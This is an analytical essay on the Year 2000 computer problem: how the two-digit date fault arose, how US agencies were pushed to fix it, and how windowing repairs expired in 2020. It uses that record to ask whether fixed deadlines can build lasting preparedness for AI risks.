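# Can fixed deadlines build lasting preparedness for AI risks? The record of the Year 2000 problem

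## The Year 2000 problem and what would count as lasting preparedness

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in computers that stored years as two digits and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding the affected systems, repairing or replacing them, and testing the results. They had to finish before 1 January 2000, a deadline nobody could postpone, and the date passed with few serious failures. People have argued ever since about whether the work prevented a disaster or the danger was small all along. Fewer have asked what lasting benefits the organizations that did the work had some years later. That question now matters to people preparing for risks from artificial intelligence (AI), because governments, AI developers and forecasters have attached dates to those risks too.

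### The fault and where it came from

*New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) illustrates the fault with a person born in 1950. In 1999, a program that works with two-digit years correctly computes the person's age as 99 − 50 = 49. In 2000, the same program computes 00 − 50 = −50 instead of 50. It might then carry on, write −50 into a database as if it were true, or stop, and its owners could seldom predict which. Sorting and comparing dates went wrong in the same way, and not only in 2000. In 1992, Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds at the age of 104, because her record gave her year of birth as "88" and 92 − 88 = 4 (Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*).

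Storing years as two digits had been a sensible choice because early business computers took their data from punched cards with 80 columns, and storage was expensive. Leasing one megabyte of disk cost about $175 a month in 1963, or around $900 in 1999 money, compared with less than ten cents in 1999, according to Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999). Dates took up perhaps 3 percent of all stored data, so leaving out the "19" saved about 1 percent of the space.

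Programmers kept using two-digit years even after storage prices fell. IBM's System/360, the dominant large computer of the 1960s, had room for four-digit years. But Honeywell had announced a cheap rival that imitated IBM's older machines, so IBM made the System/360 run its customers' old programs, which used two-digit years. Programmers also reused old code because tested code brought fewer new errors. COBOL, the main programming language for business, allowed a year field of any length. Bob Bemer, who helped create it, later said that nobody would have had to worry if programmers had typed "PIC 9999" (a four-digit field) instead of "PIC 99". Few of them expected it to matter. According to Thomas, Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before he became head of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had never imagined them lasting more than a few years.

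Official standards then adopted the two-digit year. In 1967 the White House ordered the National Bureau of Standards to settle how computers should record dates, and the bureau kept two-digit years under pressure from the Pentagon, as Time magazine recounted in 1999. The federal standard of November 1968 gave dates six digits, so that 1 April 1971 became 710401, but allowed four-digit years for data that covered more than one century. An American national standard of 1971 specified four-digit years but let users shorten them to two digits or even one.

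Correcting a single date field was easy, but finding all of them and proving that the corrections worked was hard. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a study for the US Commerce Department, attributed most of the cost to searching and testing, since a repair could introduce new errors. The railroad Union Pacific had 7,000 COBOL programs with 12 million lines of code, and expected the conversion to take 100 people a year.

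### From the first warnings to the quiet rollover

Bemer and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for the four-digit year in 1960, according to Time's chronology. His *What's the Date?* (Honeywell Computer Journal, 1971) described the new national standard and urged "extreme caution" in using its shorter year formats for machine processing. Loeb counts this as the first published warning of Y2K, which is generous, since the article mentions neither the year 2000 nor what might go wrong in it. In 1979, Bemer wrote explicitly in the magazine Interface Age that a program "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000".

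A few organizations started early, but most did not. By 1996 the US Social Security Administration had put at least 300 staff-years into its software since 1989, and the New York Stock Exchange had finished its own program after seven years and $30 million. *Year 2000 Problem*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Nunno, 1999), dates the first congressional hearing to 16 April 1996. That was seventeen years after Bemer's explicit warning and three years and eight months before the deadline. So a date known in advance had prompted rather few people to act while it was still far away.

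After 1996 the work sped up, helped by reporting requirements and emergency funding. In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen, to oversee federal agencies and coordinate with states, companies and other countries. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, called the council's role essential.

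The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that it knew of hundreds of computer faults since the rollover on 1 January, most of them quickly corrected and none seriously disruptive. Some were typical Year 2000 date errors. By mid-February, contractors for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims with service dates of 1900 or 2099. The committee thought that nobody would ever know the full number of failures, because companies and countries had no reason to report them. It published these findings on 29 February 2000 and disbanded the same day.

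### What it cost

Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years, puts the worldwide cost at between $300 billion and $500 billion but says the estimate "is not well evidenced". Such estimates rely mostly on figures from market-research firms. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) gave two early forecasts, and Computerworld's tenth-anniversary article, *Y2K*, gave a later count.

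| Estimate by | When | What it covers | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner Group | 1996 | World, forecast | $600 billion | Washington Technology |
| Input | 1996 | World, forecast | $56 billion | Washington Technology |
| US Commerce Department | November 1999 | United States, 1995–2001 | about $100 billion | Brown and Campbell |
| Gartner Group | by February 2000 | United States | $150–225 billion | Senate Special Committee |
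| International Data Corporation (IDC) | by February 2000 | World (US share) | $320 billion ($134 billion) | Senate Special Committee |
| A Newsweek journalist | by February 2000 | World | $500 billion | Senate Special Committee |
| IDC | 2006 | World, before 2000 | $308 billion | Computerworld |

The low end of the familiar range matches IDC's counts. The high end matches one journalist's figure.

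The forecasts of 1996 differ more than tenfold, because forecasters disagreed about how much code would need work. Gartner multiplied the 575 billion lines of code it believed to be in use by $1.10 a line, as if owners would check and rewrite all of it. Charles Billingsley of Input objected that about 80 percent of date routines are never used in a calculation and could stay as they were, which would cut the bill to $120 billion. Gartner's Bruce Hall replied that companies would have to pay for the checking before they knew which routines to leave alone. One Gartner client had found about a million date routines in 55 million lines, and Hall thought three-quarters of them might need repair. Neither man could know that automated tools would soon bring the price down. Thomas recalls that analysts expected it to exceed $4 a line by 1998, but that it fell to a few pennies.

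Estimates of U.S. spending made after most of the work was done still differ by a factor of two. Organizations never agreed on a method of counting, as the Senate committee noted, and they had no clear line between repair and ordinary modernization. Much of the money came out of existing computing budgets, and Brown and Campbell thought that some of it paid for new equipment that firms would have bought within a few years. The most reliable figure is probably the federal government's own $8.34 billion, because one office compiled it. Congress had heard a figure of $30 billion at its first hearing. The blurred line between repair and modernization also affects any judgment of what lasted, since a system bought in 1998 to beat the deadline is counted as a cost in these totals but may still have been running ten years later.

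### A calendar date, an imposed date and a forecast

Y2K had one famous date and a good many lesser ones, of three kinds.

The first of January 2000 would arrive whatever anyone did, and its arrival would set off the fault, so people knew both when the trouble would come and what it would be. Even so, the trouble peaked around that date and was not confined to it. In the last days of December 1999, card machines across Britain rejected valid cards because their software looked four working days ahead and reached the year 2000 early. Some Unix operating systems will have a similar problem in 2038, when the counters they use to store the time reach their maximum value.

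An authority can also impose a date. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, first told federal agencies to finish repairing their systems by December 1998 and to have them in service by November 1999. It then brought those dates forward to September 1998 and March 1999. Only 13 of the 24 major departments and agencies met the March date. Missing it did not itself cause any computer to fail, and the agencies that did so faced only whatever OMB and Congress chose to do about it. The deadline was fixed for the people doing the work, because their agencies could not move it, but OMB could and already had. For a while it looked as if European governments would have to delay the euro, planned for 1 January 1999, because of Y2K, a problem whose own date nobody could move.

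The remaining dates were forecasts. Gartner expected Y2K problems to peak in mid-2000, with some lingering into 2003. Brown and Campbell expected them to be essentially over by 2001. A forecaster can revise such a date or get it wrong without anyone missing a deadline. Such a date obliges no one to act until some authority adopts it.

The dates attached to AI are all either imposed or forecast. Companies have pledged to publish safety measures by a certain day, legislators have written dates into law, and forecasters have named years in which AI might overtake human abilities. No known moment will trigger the harm, and nobody knows when it will come, or whether it will. Y2K is still worth studying because it tested a deadline under the most favorable conditions: a certain date, a known fault and a great deal of money. If even that left little lasting preparedness, a pledge that its author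 can withdraw is unlikely to do better on its own. If it left a good deal, we need to ask which part of the arrangement was responsible. Loeb compares the computers that had quietly become part of power grids and banks by the 1990s with the AI systems now entering finance, telecommunications and the oil industry. That comparison concerns dependence and leaves the question of timing open. OMB raised the timing objection as early as 2000, when its comments on GAO's review called Y2K "a finite problem with a fixed deadline" and therefore much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. GAO agreed that Y2K was finite but held that its methods, above all strong central leadership, would carry over. In this respect AI is far more like security than like Y2K, so OMB's objection applies to it at least as strongly.

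### Telling lasting capacity from a one-off effort

Lasting capacity here means staff, records, practices, institutions or repairs that remain in use after the deadline. A one-off effort meets the deadline but leaves little that anyone uses or maintains afterwards. Both can produce a successful rollover, but five checks made several years later can distinguish them.

| Check | Signs of lasting capacity | Signs of a one-off effort |
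|---|---|---|
| Repairs | The system still handles dates correctly and needs no second repair | The repair only moved the fault to a later year, or staff set the clock back |
| Records | Staff still update and use the lists of systems, the test plans and the contingency plans (rehearsed ways to keep working when a system fails) | The files exist, but nobody has changed them since 2000 |
| Staff | People with the skills still work there and train others | Contractors and rehired retirees left when the project ended |
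| Budget | The regular yearly budget pays for the work | Emergency money paid for it and then ran out |
| Offices | Some office still has the duty and the authority | The office closed and handed its duties to no one |

An organization can pass one check and fail another, and the mixed cases are likely to be the common ones.

A test of lasting preparedness has to look several years past the deadline. In September 2000, GAO wrote that the Y2K effort had produced reusable plans, processes and inventories, citing agencies' own accounts. The State Department, for instance, expected to base future testing on its Y2K test plans. But only nine months had passed since the event, and GAO had not assessed the validity of what the agencies reported. GAO also found that nobody had kept up the focused, government-wide leadership that the President's Council had provided. The Senate committee's report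 likewise praised the new partnerships between government and industry, but it also listed temporary patches, and clocks set back abroad, that still needed permanent repair.

The closure of a Y2K office is a poor sign only if its work was unfinished or bound to return. An office whose only task was to prepare date fields for the year 2000 had good reason to close, but one that also knew which systems depended on which had knowledge that would be needed in the next emergency. It can also be hard to tell whether an office survived because of Y2K. In May 1998, while the Y2K work was under way, President Clinton signed a directive giving the United States five years to become able to protect its critical infrastructure, such as power, banking and water, including from attacks on computers. The commission whose work led to the directive had cited Y2K as one example of the country's dependence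 on computers. An infrastructure office still at work in 2003 might therefore owe its existence to Y2K, the directive or both, and finding out would require its staff lists, budget lines and inherited files.

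## How the date brought money, attention and accountability

The first progress reports required of US federal agencies showed that 21 percent of their mission-critical systems were compliant, or able to handle dates after 1999 correctly, on 15 May 1997, a little over two and a half years before the deadline. Mission-critical systems were those an agency could not do its essential work without. By December 1999 the figure was 99.9 percent. GAO took both numbers from OMB, which got them from the agencies, so they depend on the agencies' own counts. The improvement was still real, and much of it came late. In September 1998 OMB counted only half of the systems as ready (Government Executive, 1998), so agencies finished nearly all the rest in the last fifteen months.

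### What the government did

In February 1997, GAO added Y2K to its list of "high-risk" areas, which it had kept since 1990 for government operations especially vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement. The label brought no money and no penalty, but GAO wanted to draw attention to the problem. In a draft guide issued the same month, it told agencies that they "must start now".

The guide divided the work into five phases, which GAO's *Defense Computers* (1998), a review of the Navy, defines most clearly. In the awareness phase, an agency defined the problem, won its top managers' support, formed a program team and settled on a strategy. In assessment, it listed every system, identified those its main business depended on, and decided whether to repair, replace or retire each one. In renovation, it made the repairs, including changes to the links through which systems exchanged data.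 In validation, it tested the changed systems, separately and together, under realistic operating conditions, and in implementation it put them into service.

Gartner and the Mitre Corporation, a government research contractor, thought the first two phases should take less than 30 percent of the effort. The Navy spent about 60 percent of the available time on them. It had never had a full list of its systems, and its chief information officer had five full-time people to oversee more than 2,000 systems and 300,000 personal computers. No federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K, according to John Koskinen of the President's Council. Only two of the guide's 52 key processes dealt with contingency plans, according to a National Academies Press study of the Air Force's Y2K work, and a year later GAO had to write a separate guide on them.

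OMB collected reports every quarter. In the second round it sorted the 24 major agencies into three tiers: four with too little evidence of progress, twelve whose progress worried it, and eight that seemed on course. In 1998 it made the sixteen agencies in the lower two tiers report monthly. Koskinen met every month with senior managers from the agencies that were behind, and Vice President Gore joined him for a meeting with their leaders.

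Congress held more than 100 hearings in four years. Its most persistent member was Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on government management. Horn, a former university professor, gave the agencies letter grades. Route Fifty's *4 agencies earn A's on 2000 report card* (1996) covered the first set, when he judged that only seven of 24 agencies were preparing effectively. A year later he told the House that some had gone "completely backward", according to the Congressional Record (1997). By February 1999 he admitted to "a little joy that agencies are actually listening", Government Executive (1999) reported. *Horn issues final Y2K report cards, chastises agencies that still aren't ready* (Dat, 1999) gave the last overall grade as B+.

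| Report card | Agencies with an A of any kind | Agencies at the bottom | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1996 | 4 | 4 failed and 10 got a D | Route Fifty |
| September 1997 | 1 | 3 failed | Congressional Record, National Academies Press |
| June 1998 | 5 | 6 failed | Government Executive |
| September 1998 | 2 | 6 failed | Government Executive |
| February 1999 | 11 | 3 failed | Government Executive |
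| Late 1999 | 15 | Justice got a D | Dat |

The grades appear to have motivated the officials they were meant for. The Energy Department told GAO that conspicuous measures like these got senior managers' attention and motivated them. One Air Force official thought Horn had probably done more than anybody to spur the work. The grades were weaker as evidence of readiness. Horn himself said that they relied on what agencies reported, according to Nextgov's *Rep. Horn gives agencies 'F' for Y2K work* (1998), and GAO found that some of those reports were wrong. GAO recommended outside checks, and OMB later required every agency to have its results independently verified.

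The money came late too. At first the Navy and the other armed services got nothing extra, and their managers had to pay for repairs from their existing budgets. GAO told the Senate in June 1999 that the 24 agencies had reported spending about $72 million in fiscal year 1996, $830 million in 1997 and more than $2.7 billion in 1998. In October 1998, with fifteen months left, Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds, of which $1.1 billion went to the Defense Department and the rest to civilian agencies. Defense planned to spend most of its share on testing, while the civilian agencies put most of theirs into repairs and new personal computers and networks. The Treasury said it could not have made some of its critical systems compliant without this money. Not all of it paid for extra work. In several cases Congress had reduced an agency's ordinary budget request, and the emergency fund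 helped make up the difference, although part of the original request had nothing to do with Y2K.

The federal government postponed other work to make time for Year 2000 repairs. The agency that ran Medicare postponed all or part of seven provisions of the Balanced Budget Act of 1997. Congress delayed the start of 13 tax provisions so that the Internal Revenue Service could finish its repairs. The State Department froze all other system development in September 1998. GAO listed computer security among the needs that had kept growing in the meantime. A fixed deadline can therefore draw people and money away from a danger that has no deadline, even one that will last longer.

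### The aviation agency's late recovery

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Transportation Department agency that runs US air traffic control, formed a Y2K team in 1996 but did not appoint a program manager until July 1997. By the time GAO's *FAA Computer Systems* (1998) appeared the following January, the manager had retired, the agency-wide plan was still a draft, and the manager's position carried no authority to enforce it. Each of FAA's 13 divisions could decide whether, when and how to repair its systems. FAA had decided what to do about only 84 of the 329 systems it then considered critical. GAO wrote that at that pace the agency "will not make it in time".

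GAO described how a single date error might delay flights. The main computer in the centers that guide aircraft between airports used the date to work out the day of the week, then loaded the flight plans for that day. 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, but 1 January 1900 was a Monday, so an unrepaired computer could have loaded the wrong plans. FAA thought it had fixed this error, but it could not say how many others there were because it had not finished looking.

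Outsiders were already pressing FAA when the report came out. OMB had warned that it would presume against any Transportation request for new information technology in the 1999 budget, except for Y2K work. Airlines had told FAA that their own repairs would be useless if its systems failed. After the report, congressional subcommittees called FAA's head, Jane Garvey, to testify several times during 1998, according to LLRX's *Y2K and the Federal Aviation Administration* (1998). FAA then set up a central program office, gave it a strategy and common standards, and started a database of milestones. But in August, GAO's *FAA Systems* (1998) called it doubtful that FAA could do everything in time, and in February 1999 Horn still gave the Transportation Department a failing grade. In March FAA had about 4,500 installations left, each for one system at one site. It reported them finished on 30 June,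 and the department announced that all 424 critical systems and 204 others were compliant.

GAO checked a sample of this work that summer, covering 49 installations of 18 systems at eight sites. It found the documentation in order wherever FAA's rules required any, though it did not test whether the repairs worked. However, the contractor that reviewed FAA's paperwork had removed the handwritten checklists showing how it had resolved its doubts. FAA had also told staff to report any later change to a compliant system, since a change could bring the fault back. The Y2K office had received three such reports, but FAA's maintenance records from July and August listed 967 changes that seemed to require a report. FAA officials thought that staff had made many of these changes before July and logged them late. In the last report card, Horn still criticized the agency for having critical systems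 that were not ready.

On 1 January 2000, a system that warns of dangerous winds near runways stopped working at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in severe weather. The FAA reported no effect on safety or service. The claim that all systems were compliant had been an exaggeration, but the agency had made a substantial recovery. It had done little in 1996, although the deadline was the same. The difference in 1998 was that a central office had a plan and the authority to carry it out, while people outside the agency kept asking for results.

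### Five features of an effective date

This pressure was possible partly because nobody could move the Y2K deadline. The FAA had planned to finish listing its systems by 31 May 1997 but did not finish until 29 December. Agencies routinely miss dates like that, but they could not postpone 1 January 2000, so every delay reduced the time left for testing.

The date also applied to everyone at once, whereas ordinary software faults, as one Air Force interviewee remarked, affect different people at different times. Organizations shared the deadline and their systems exchanged data, so they had reason to watch and help each other. The President's Council set up more than 25 working groups by industry, with over 250 outside organizations. The Medicare agency directly contacted about 1.2 million health care providers, which it had never done before.

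Staff could also test whether a system was ready by setting its clock forward. The Department of Housing and Urban Development ranked the links between its systems by risk and tested the riskiest with both current and future dates. The Department of Defense ran 36 operational evaluations and 31 tests that followed a task from end to end. Nobody could test everything, and the Air Force eventually shifted from asking whether each device was compliant to asking which missions depended on it. Still, an auditor could check a claim that half of the systems were ready.

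The method of repair was also known. GAO told agencies that the problem was mainly managerial, and OMB later noted that Y2K had required no long-term research. Commercial tools automated enough of the work to prevent the feared shortage of programmers. A manager who fell behind could blame a lack of staff or money, but could not claim that nobody knew how to do the work.

It was also clear whom to blame if a system failed. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that managers whose programs stopped would be "held accountable for the viability of their organization". A failure looks like negligence only when the date is certain, a repair is available and a test would have found the fault; otherwise, the person in charge has a defense.

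### Who would be blamed

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) thought that the wish to avoid blame explained most of the response. He believed most of the money was wasted and asked why so few people had objected. In his account, someone inside an organization who had doubts could argue for "fix on failure", which meant leaving a system alone and repairing it only if it broke. If nothing broke, the organization saved some money and the doubter gained a little. If something did break, even for an unrelated reason, the doubter would take the blame. Someone who argued for repairing everything faced no such risk, because if nothing broke, the repairs would seem to have worked.

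Lawsuits made the choice more lopsided, especially in the United States. Quiggin argued that American juries had little sympathy for organizations that knowingly ignored a small risk. Jurors could understand Y2K, and they would hear that a complete repair had been possible. Nobody expected a lawsuit for having repaired too much, and he noted that none followed. Too few people spoke up, because a skeptic would bear the risk personally while any savings would go to society as a whole. He thought consultants had taken advantage of the scare to sell their services, but had not invented it.

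The Air Force interviews in the National Academies Press study support what he said. Staff were ordered to show "due diligence", a legal phrase for taking reasonable care, and they came to read it as covering almost anything anybody mentioned. One recalled that the only way to leave something out was to guarantee "zero probability" of an error, which nobody could do. At one base, they listed the traffic lights and tested whether the barriers at a railroad crossing would come down. Another interviewee said political pressure made them look at everything instead of the things that mattered. The fear that got the FAA moving also led people to check crossing barriers, and the system of blame did not distinguish such checks from more important work.

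Fear of lawsuits also kept companies quiet. One Air Force team could not get its suppliers to say whether their products were compliant. The President's Council found that companies feared liability for anything they said about their products or tests. In October 1998, Congress responded with a law that gave limited protection to companies sharing Y2K information, and large telephone companies then offered to help smaller ones. A second law, in July 1999, limited suits over Y2K failures. Some cases still reached the courts, and LegiStorm lists a GAO letter of September 2000 on those that invoked the second law. Quiggin thought the United States was the country most driven by the threat of lawsuits, but Congress weakened that threat in the last fifteen months before 2000 because it was hindering preparations.

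### What the date did by itself

The date alone did not get the work started early. The first congressional hearing came 25 years after Bemer's 1971 article. In January 1988 the federal standard for dates changed to one that "highly recommends" four-digit years when agencies exchange data. Most organizations, including the Air Force, took no organized action for more than five years, because the cost of changing their data seemed far greater than the threat. In 1995 the Air Force had three people working on the problem at headquarters level. One of them remembered feeling like "vacuum cleaner salesmen" when they tried to interest their superiors.

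Quiggin's theory does not fully explain this, since the payoffs he describes were in principle the same in 1988. Two things probably changed. Managers in 1988 could expect someone else to be in charge by 2000, and few people outside computing knew about the fault. It is hard to blame a manager for ignoring a risk that the public has never heard of. The hearings, GAO's label and the report cards removed that excuse by making Y2K a known risk, the kind that juries and legislators punish people for ignoring.

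Countries also responded very differently to the same date. Britain created an agency, Action 2000, and gave it £70 million to train small and medium-sized businesses. Australia's federal government spent A$544 million. Italy repaired only its critical systems. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, less than eleven months before the deadline, and the body's head estimated that 15 percent of Italians knew what the problem was. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. The United States and Australia announced plans to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some of the countries they thought unready, and a British body advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. A later section compares how these countries fared.

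Quiggin gave two reasons for the pattern. News and worry traveled fast among English-speaking countries, and Australian newspapers reprinted American warnings within days. Those countries also shared a legal tradition in which people sue over harm, so an Australian company that waited to fix its systems until they failed ran a legal risk similar to an American company's. Both reasons are plausible, but his evidence cannot separate them because he examines no country that shared only the language or only the legal tradition. He also does not measure legal risk or compare national spending. The United States had more to lose than most countries because it had close to half of the world's computer capacity, by GAO's account, though Quiggin is right that Italy also had many computers.

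Some of his facts suggest that lawsuits were not the main force. He observed that the Australian federal government worked more systematically than the rest of the economy. If juries had been the chief worry, one would expect private companies to have led. He also inferred that most small American businesses successfully waited and repaired systems when they failed, although they faced the same courts as large ones. In the US federal program, officials say that Horn, the auditors and their own superiors moved them to act. They hardly mention courts, except to explain why suppliers kept silent and why everything was checked. Accountability seems to have mattered a great deal, and lawsuits were one form of it.

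A date without legal liability can therefore still work if someone else can embarrass or penalize those who miss it. The federal program did this with public grades, repeated testimony and a budget office that could refuse money. This took staff and years of work, and it relied on a measure of progress that outsiders could check. Quiggin's account implies that without such a substitute for liability, even a date that nobody can move will get the Italian response, and a date that can be moved by the people who set it should get a weaker one. Those people also have to decide what they will check afterwards, because Horn graded agencies on how much they had repaired, but nobody graded them on whether the repairs were needed.

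## Repairs to the code: what lasted and what failed again in 2020

OMB's counts of compliant systems did not show how long each repair would last. In 1999, a patch that would fail at the end of 2019 could pass the same tests as a permanent one. Programmers' main choices were to store the year as four digits (date expansion), keep two digits and use a cut-off number to work out the century (windowing), or replace the whole system. The choice made little difference on 1 January 2000.

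### Three repairs

Date expansion was the remedy Bemer had wanted since 1960. The *CS 477 Lecture Notes* recommend it to anyone with enough time because it "lasts forever" and people find four-digit years natural to read. But programmers had to change every declaration, calculation, input and output that involved a date, and convert all the stored files and the links to other computers.

Windowing left the stored data alone and added a rule to the program. Under this rule, a two-digit year yy means 2000 + yy if it is below a cut-off P, and 1900 + yy otherwise. With P = 20, "19" becomes 2019 and "20" becomes 1920. The program can therefore represent only the years 1920 to 2019, and on 1 January 2020 it reads the year as 1920. Computer Weekly's *Has Y2K windowing been addressed by banks or is Y2.02K a risk?* gives the example of a bank customer born in 1984, whose age is calculated as 35 in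 2019 and −64 in 2020.

A higher cut-off lasts longer but covers fewer past years. With P = 50, the window runs to the end of 2049, but the program reads a birth year of 1949 as 2049. An office with elderly customers had good reason to keep P low. Some programmers used a sliding window, in which the program recalculates the cut-off as the years pass. A sliding window never runs out, but it loses an old year for every new one. A commenter on Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* recalled rejecting a sliding window for that reason.

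In ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999), Mark Buchner, the head of a software firm, put the code for windowing at perhaps three lines. The hard part was knowing where to insert them, and no tool could guarantee to find every place. Windowing removed the need to convert files but not the need for this search, which was one of the two big costs of Y2K work. It also left some work for later. Somebody had to keep track of the cut-offs, which could differ between systems, and sorting needed workarounds because "00" still came before "99" in the stored data.

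Buchner also described a variant called encapsulation, which shifts dates back 28 years. The calendar repeats after 28 years, so 1 January 1972 and 1 January 2000 were both Saturdays. A program that depends on the day of the week, like the FAA's flight-plan computer, therefore still works correctly. The program adds the 28 years back when it prints a report or fills a screen. Its internal year will reach 99 in 2027, so any system still running on this repair will need attention by 2028.

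Windowing nearly cost some companies more than they expected because the method was patented. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas obtained the patent and gave it to the inventor, Bruce Dickens. His lawyer said in late 1999 that he was writing to companies that might have infringed it. An analyst at Giga Information Group expected demands of $50,000 to $100,000 per company, according to a CNET story that Ericson (1999) reposted as *Y2K windowing Patient*. The news site LWN pointed out that the Linux kernel, the core of the free operating system, also used windowing. The kernel's cut-off of 70 will last until the end of 2069.

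| Repair | Cost and speed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Date expansion | Slow and expensive, because programs, files and links to other systems must all change | Until the year 9999 |
| Windowing | Quick and cheap, because the stored data stay as they are | Until the window ends (with P = 20, after 2019). A sliding window has no end but loses old years |
| Replacement | Usually the most expensive, and staff must learn new ways of working, but the organization gets a newer system | As long as the new system stays in use and stores dates properly |

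### The failures of January 2020

The incident that looks most like an expired window was minor. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency acknowledged a car sale in a letter dated 1920, some 45 years before the agency existed. The Register's *Y2K quick-fix crick?* (2020) suggested that the cause was an old window with a cut-off of 20. The agency said only that it looked like a "blip" in printing the date.

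The trouble in Poland was more serious. Cash registers made by Novitus, one of the country's three largest manufacturers, failed to roll over to 2020, and shops, pharmacies and cinemas had to stop selling. In a report for Radio Kraków, *Gigantyczna awaria kas fiskalnych w całej Polsce*, Gut and Niemiec quoted a pharmacist who knew of firms with 200 registers, none of them working. Novitus could not repair the registers remotely, so every one had to go to a service center. The company blamed a clock error but did not explain it further.

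The wrestling game WWE 2K20 crashed when players opened any of its main modes. GamesIndustry.biz's *2K Games resolves New Year bug in WWE 2K20* reported that setting the date back by a day made the game work again, and the publisher issued a repair within 24 hours. The game was only a few months old, but the series was about twenty years old, and some of the game's code may have been too. The publisher did not confirm the cause.

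New York's parking meters were the best-known case, but windowing probably didn't cause their failure. About 14,000 meters stopped taking cards on 1 January. In *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020), NYC DOT reported that crews had repaired just over 1,750 by 3 January and that the same software had failed in dozens of other American cities. The manufacturer, Flowbird, blamed an anti-fraud setting. According to CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards*, the city said the software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020 and that the vendor had never updated it. In *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, Ducklin doubted that this was a Y2K-type fault, partly because he understood that the meters had failed on 2 January. Flowbird dated the failure to 1 January, which removes that argument, but its explanation supports his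 conclusion. An expiry date that nobody updated is a different fault from windowing, but it reflects much the same kind of neglect.

Splunk, whose software collects and searches the records that other computers produce, found its problem in time. Naked Security's *Splunk customers should update now to dodge Y2K-style bug* (2019) covered the company's warning on 27 November. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* explained that one file recognized two-digit years only up to 19. From 1 January, unpatched copies would put wrong dates on incoming data, and customers could correct those dates only by patching the software and loading the data again. According to Slashdot's extract from a New Scientist article, 92 of the 100 largest American companies used Splunk, and the bug was fixed the same week it was discovered.

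Splunk dates from 2003, so its programmers introduced its two-digit-year limit after the Y2K repairs. The replacement code has a similar limit. It accepts only two-digit years beginning with 9, 0, 1 or 2, so it stops at 29. The same notice covered a limit on dates counted in seconds, which was due to run out in September 2020. By my arithmetic, the new code extended that limit only to November 2023, unless a later version changed it again.

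A window can also misread old dates as recent ones. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had an app for people applying to stay after Brexit, and it read the birth year of Giovanni Palmiero, aged 101, as 2019 instead of 1919. Palmiero, who was applying at an advice center in London, was asked to have his parents confirm his age, according to IT Pro's *Home Office glitch sees Y2K bug strike 20-years later*. The same kind of error led to Mary Bandar's invitation to join the four-year-olds. IT Pro suspected a leftover Y2K fix, but the app was new, so its programmers had more likely repeated the old mistake. No maker or owner in any of these cases publicly blamed a Y2K window.

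### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

In January 2020, New Scientist traced the failures to "a lazy fix" made 20 years earlier and reported an estimate that 80 percent of computers "fixed in 1999" had been repaired by windowing. The passage that naib, a computer forum user, copied from the article does not give the source or method of the estimate.

The figure changed as it spread. O'Gara (2020), in the security site SecureWorld, quoted it exactly. Scoop's *Y2K bug has a 2020 echo* gave it as 80 percent of the "quick fixes" of the 1990s, which is a different quantity. A second New Scientist article, which anorlunda posted to a physics forum in *Could Lazy Y2K Fixes Still Haunt Us?*, applied the figure to computers in general. New Scientist also described the window as covering 00 to 20, which would have delayed the failures until 2021. A programmer quoted in Mott's *Y2K20?* correctly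 gave the range as 00 to 19.

Two older figures measure something else. The Giga analyst thought in 1999 that roughly 90 percent of companies had used some form of windowing, but that would include a company that windowed one program and expanded the rest. *So we don't live in a vacuum?* (Ericson, 2000), a mailing-list post, reports that 56 percent of packaged software products used windowing, or 66 percent including those that combined it with expansion. Ericson had copied the list from elsewhere and warned that he had not checked it. Windowing was therefore likely the most common repair, especially late in the work, but the 80 percent figure is a guess of unknown origin and can't serve as a measurement.

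New Scientist's claim that 1920 to 2020 was the standard window is less well supported. Of the 18 products with fixed windows on Ericson's list, only Cognos PowerPlay had one that ended in 2019. CNET gave 30 as the typical cut-off. An unnamed specialist who had worked on Y2K at several British banks told Computer Weekly that 20 was common there, but that the figure varied. If most windows had years left to run, the small number of failures in January 2020 is weak evidence of how many organizations had gone back to finish the repairs.

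### Why the patch won

Buchner recalled that people in the business had first considered expansion "a far superior strategic solution". By May 1999 they were turning to windowing because they were running out of time. The Project Management Institute's *Reflection on Y2K* bets that more than half of companies started at least a year too late. Nobody could move the deadline, so companies packed the work into less time, with a great deal of overtime. Federal agencies had left much of their work just as late.

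Programmers could also window one program at a time and put each back into service, whereas an expanded date was of little use until every program that read it could handle eight digits. With a fixed deadline and limited staff, they had to give something up, and they gave up how long the repairs would last, which no one would notice for years.

Windowing was often a sensible choice. One Slashdot reader said he had repaired a payroll system with sliding windows for about 1 million, when rewriting it would have cost dozens of millions. Some federal officials expected to replace their windowed systems before the windows ran out, and many organizations presumably did replace theirs in time. *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (Dorobek, 1999) quotes Kathleen Adams, who had worked on the Social Security Administration's systems, as saying she did not expect the expiring windows to be "a big deal",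 and on the evidence of 2020 she was right. Don Arnold of the contractor Wang Federal objected that people had once dismissed Y2K itself with the same argument, that the old systems would be gone by then.

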